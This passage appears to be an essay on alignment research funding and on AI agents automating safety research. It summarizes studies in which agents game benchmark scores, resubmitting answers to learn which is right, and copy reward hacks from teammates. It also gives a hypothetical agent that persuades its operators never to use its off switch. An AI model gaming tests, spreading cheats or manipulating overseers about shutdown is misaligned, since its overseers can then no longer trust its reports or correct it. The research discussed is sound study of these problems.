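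Wentworth thinks something similar happens inside AI companies. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will hear several accounts of the danger from serious people and tend to adopt the one most compatible with going ahead.

He also sees newcomers turn away from hard problems before any funder has judged them, so he doesn't think selection explains everything. A third character, Carol, studies the same problem as Alice and reaches its central difficulty, that people can't trust the sensors. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate ones, but she sees no way to begin and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, such as that partial progress is useful or that future AI systems will deal with the hard part.

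Wentworth traces this flinching to recruitment. He believes most newcomers have come through student groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. In his view, these groups attract fairly typical science students, while the hardest problems need roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He says the ability matters, not the degree, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He would recruit people with that ability directly and have them form a mostly separate community, with ILIAD as an early example.

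### Replies to Wentworth

The most important reply is that people may be right to choose tractable problems. If nobody knows how to start on a problem, another year of work on it may achieve nothing, and a less important problem that people can make progress on can be the better choice. Wentworth acknowledges that his selection model is compatible with this. The 50 people in the example would leave the hard problem just as fast if it were worthless. He assumes that the field is working on the wrong things and refers readers to earlier posts for the argument.

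One reviewer made this objection while assessing the post for LessWrong's annual review, which ended in early 2026. The reviewer gave the post −4 points and thought most of it amounted to someone who likes physics-style theory complaining that other people have different tastes. The reviewer also said that Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, but gave no figures. MATS could check this from its application records. Even if the fellows are highly qualified, the selection argument would still hold, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability.

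Leo Gao, who helped found EleutherAI, replied that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. On this view, the number of people working on the hard problem matters more than their share of the field. If a thousand more researchers came to work on easy problems, that share would fall sharply even if nobody left the hard one. Gao's reply is reassuring only if those few people can keep their funding, and in the example above most of them can't.

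A more sympathetic reviewer gave the post +4 and found its accounts of flinching and recruitment insightful, but questioned whether researchers must always face the central problem directly. People with well-developed taste can also do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, much as scientists do when they want to understand something rather than solve a particular problem. Singular learning theory supports this point, since Watanabe developed it for statistics and alignment researchers later found a use for it.

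Funders can also counter the pull toward easy problems. By early 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund had raised its standard for grants to study the inner workings of models, because other funders were paying for such research and it wanted to encourage different approaches. This policy is close to the one Kitcher's model supports. Members of the separate community Wentworth proposes would have fewer chances to discover that their view of the core problem is mistaken, because they would talk mainly to people who share it.

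### What data would settle it

Surveys of published work, such as Arb Research's annual review, can't test the selection claim because they would omit someone who spent two years on a hard problem without results, whether that person had quit or was still trying.

Funders' application records would be much better evidence. People who don't know the outcomes could read several years of applications, including rejected ones, and rate how hard each problem was and how much a solution would help. Researchers could then check who asked for a second grant, who got one and who changed subject. If Wentworth is right about selection, people on harder problems should drop out more often than equally able people on easier ones, mostly when their grants end. If flinching from hard problems matters more, they should change subject in the first few weeks, while they still have money.

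A funder could go further by randomly assigning successful applicants either one or three years of support. If short grants cause the drift, the people with three years should stay on hard problems longer. It would take more than three years to find out whether they solve anything, and the ratings of importance would still depend on experts who disagree. But counting who stays would be enough to show whether changing the length of grants is worth the money.

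## Automated researchers and human independents

Problems that produce visible results within a year suit both short grants and AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. By 2026 agents could search the literature on an alignment problem, propose a fix, run the experiment and try again many times a day. If they can do this for a few dollars an hour, funders have less reason to pay an independent researcher to do it.

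How much work this leaves for people depends on the kind of work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes conceptual research, which means working out what to aim for and how to measure it, from running experiments and from making particular systems more aligned. He counts designing benchmarks (standard tests that score a model) as conceptual, although experimenters currently usually do it. Most of the evidence about agents comes from problems that already had benchmarks.

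### Five agents and a leaderboard

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could mitigate ten known faults of language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

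In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model. The result and the code went to a forum and leaderboard that all five agents could read.

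The score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that a method closes:

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' target was the geometric mean of the gap closed on each, so they had to improve all of them together. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its geometric mean is 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

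They kept one further benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. On all ten, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model. The methods they selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The choice of benchmarks mattered. When a team working on hidden instructions had only one benchmark to improve, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

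### One attempt against 150

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each proposal, which Chen and colleagues then built and tested. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human proposal both passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

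In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. But this compares the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly 62 to 71% of the gap. The central idea of both was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question.

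People also had only one attempt, never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. More attempts give more chances of a lucky score. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, and random error typically shifted each score by about five points, the highest score would average about 63%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would give people 48 hours, the same scores and an agent to do their programming.

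The difference in price is harder to dismiss. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, a proposal that took eight hours cost $1,200. Agents cost about $4 an hour, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors they used for training. Even if a person's first idea is better than an agent's, agents can try many more ideas for the same money.

An earlier 2026 experiment did let people revise their work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label its examples, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as one trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached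 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents' ideas didn't always work in other settings. The best one carried over from judging chat responses to mathematics and coding, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they had implemented the idea badly.

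Agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could submit its answers twice, changing one answer the second time, and compare the scores to see which version was right. Wen and colleagues concluded that designing good tests is becoming the main obstacle in this kind of research.

### Giving the agents human ideas

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human proposal and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a proposal had to try it faithfully but could later abandon it. The two groups did about equally well.

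Giving each agent in a team a different proposal didn't help either. Chen and colleagues sorted methods for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) into eight families and measured their variety in bits, from 0 if all the methods came from one family to 3 if the eight families were equally common. Teams with five different proposals began at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared proposal at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Later in the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 92% of the methods coming from one family and 8% from another.

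Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their agents improved faster, finished higher and kept exploring different approaches when each began with its own research direction. These directions were deliberately vague, and detailed ideas written in advance worked badly. Agents may benefit from starting in different directions but not from detailed instructions, though the two studies used different problems and models. An organizer can assign agents to neglected approaches as easily as Kitcher's laboratory director could move graduate students, but nobody can assign independent researchers this way.

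Human ideas are still useful to agents, since every team began by reading human research. In tests of single runs, removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing the shared forum reduced it from 23.3% to 17.1%. For the problem of agreement with users' mistaken opinions, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published approach. A researcher who publishes a good method may contribute a lot through agents that read it, without getting any credit.

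### Research without a reliable test

Researchers at the AI Security Institute think conceptual work will be much harder to hand over to AI agents. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. Examples include deciding what an honesty test on today's models shows about a much more capable one, choosing which research directions deserve more effort, and combining many uncertain results into one estimate of danger. Proving a stated theorem doesn't qualify, because experts can agree on whether the proof works. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents eventually to invent new concepts and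 measures, and people would then have to judge whether these were any good.

Combining results is difficult because they may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies find that a model is safe, and each would have a 20% chance of finding this if the model were dangerous. If their errors are independent, all ten would miss the danger only about once in ten million times. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all of them would miss the danger if it were false, the chance that they all miss it is at least 10%.

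Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to find than people's:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes a person wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that tells the model what the test is for.
- Copies of the same model share its blind spots.
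- Agents may produce more research than people can review carefully.
- Some of their arguments may become too unfamiliar for people to follow.

In most sciences, later experiments would expose such errors, but alignment researchers might discover an error about a sufficiently capable system only after someone had deployed that system.

This argument is based on reasoning rather than measurement. People share assumptions too, as Refine's participants seem to have done. Independent researchers are most useful as a check on agents if they make different mistakes, which is more likely if they come from different fields. Researchers could test the argument by having non-specialists supervise agents on problems that specialists can already judge, then counting the errors the non-specialists miss.

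### The range of ideas

A network of agents might also explore less widely than a network of people. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had agents generate 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They gave the agents sets of five related papers and asked for new ideas. Most of the agents could also search for other papers, but only those already available when the five came out.

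Tang and Yang then collected keywords from human papers published the following year and took the most common 10% in each field as its research frontier. The agents' pooled ideas contained 28.5% of these keywords, compared with 36.5% for human papers that cited at least one of the original five.

The human authors had an advantage, because they were writing in the year that defined the frontier and could know about work the agents weren't allowed to look up. Most of the models were also small, and none was among the strongest available by the end of 2026. Coverage of the frontier doesn't rank models by the quality of their ideas, since the smallest model, with eight billion parameters, covered 36.3% and the much more capable GPT-5.4 covered 7.3%. The human papers in the GPT-5.4 comparison also covered little, at 14.2%, so coverage probably depends on how many ideas and papers are pooled.

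A bigger problem for conceptual research is that this frontier consists of popular topics. Du Toit's work on continental drift, for example, would have scored badly in the 1930s. More relevantly, Tang and Yang also found that only 10.5% of the agents' ideas asked a research question that wasn't in the original five papers, while 90.4% included a new method. They don't give the same figures for people, so this doesn't show that people ask more new questions. But it does suggest that agents given a few papers and told to be original will mostly look for new ways to answer the existing questions.

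### Cheating in a network of agents

Agents that share their work can also spread bad practice. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and instructed them not to cheat. If a program should add two numbers but a test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, correct code fails. An agent can report the fault or cheat by writing code that returns 5 in that one case.

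When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved one of 172 cheats, but other agents could still learn from the rejected cheats how to pass the test, and 34% of those who saw the cheats then cheated.

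Warnings worked much better when they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test before anyone had accepted the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, but 82% did when the warning came after the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

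Chen and colleagues' agents also shared code and scores, but a monitor read each method before training began. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of those 39 cases, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Anyone who runs a team of agents should therefore check work before it enters the shared record, and may need to remove bad work rather than just label it. None of this shows that people on a forum would copy a refuted argument as readily.

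### Theorems and the problems behind them

AI systems proved major open conjectures in 2026, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so we can no longer assume that a hard, precisely stated problem needs a human mathematician. An independent theorist may spend months trying to prove or refute a conjecture about agents or learning. An AI system might do it in days, and a proof assistant can check the result.

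AI agents are already useful for the mathematics behind one alignment agenda. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how Resolution, an AI safety startup, produced a Lean proof of resolution of singularities, a known theorem that singular learning theory relies on. A researcher and several agents wrote a 112-page plan, and the agents then wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory.

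But a proven theorem can still describe the wrong thing. Suppose a researcher defines a safe agent as one that never interferes with its off switch, and an AI system proves that a certain training method always produces such agents. Even if the proof is correct, an agent could satisfy the definition and still persuade its operators never to use the switch. Someone has to notice this and decide whether to change the definition.

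AI can also help researchers choose definitions. A theorist could ask a model for the consequences of several candidate definitions and learn in an afternoon which ones to drop. Models can suggest definitions and objections too. Progress on theorems is likely to speed up conceptual research, because it exposes bad definitions sooner. It is much less likely to settle disputes like the one over whether a thermostat has goals.

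### What independents can afford

Early in 2026, theorists who tried giving language models work every day still found them most useful for recalling known results, writing code, and completing technical proofs that needed no new concept, and nearly useless for original ideas. Models have improved considerably since then, so this may be out of date. Costs vary widely with the task.

| Project | Agents' task | Time | Approximate cost |
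|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Reduce one known fault | Up to 48 hours | $960, plus processors |
| Wen and colleagues | Train a strong model with a weak teacher | 5 days | $18,000 |
| Resolution | Write a Lean proof of a major theorem | A week | $135,000 |

BlueDot's average grant of $7,200 would pay for several runs of the first kind but less than half of the second project. The Lean proof cost more than three times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. Both Anthropic teams published their code and worked mainly with small open models, so outsiders can repeat most of their experiments. They can't repeat the experiment in which a weaker Claude model trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because its weights are private.

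Independents can still do valuable work where no benchmark exists yet. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to improve when a fault is new or rare. Emergent misalignment was such a fault until Betley and colleagues noticed it, and other teams could then measure it and look for remedies. Finding the next such fault may take little money, but someone has to take an odd result seriously before there is a benchmark for it.

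This change could hurt newcomers, because small, well-defined experiments are a common first project and funders may now prefer to give them to agents. But newcomers can also use agents to run experiments they couldn't have programmed themselves, and find out much sooner which of their ideas fail. They would still need a mentor or critical reader for ideas that no experiment can test.
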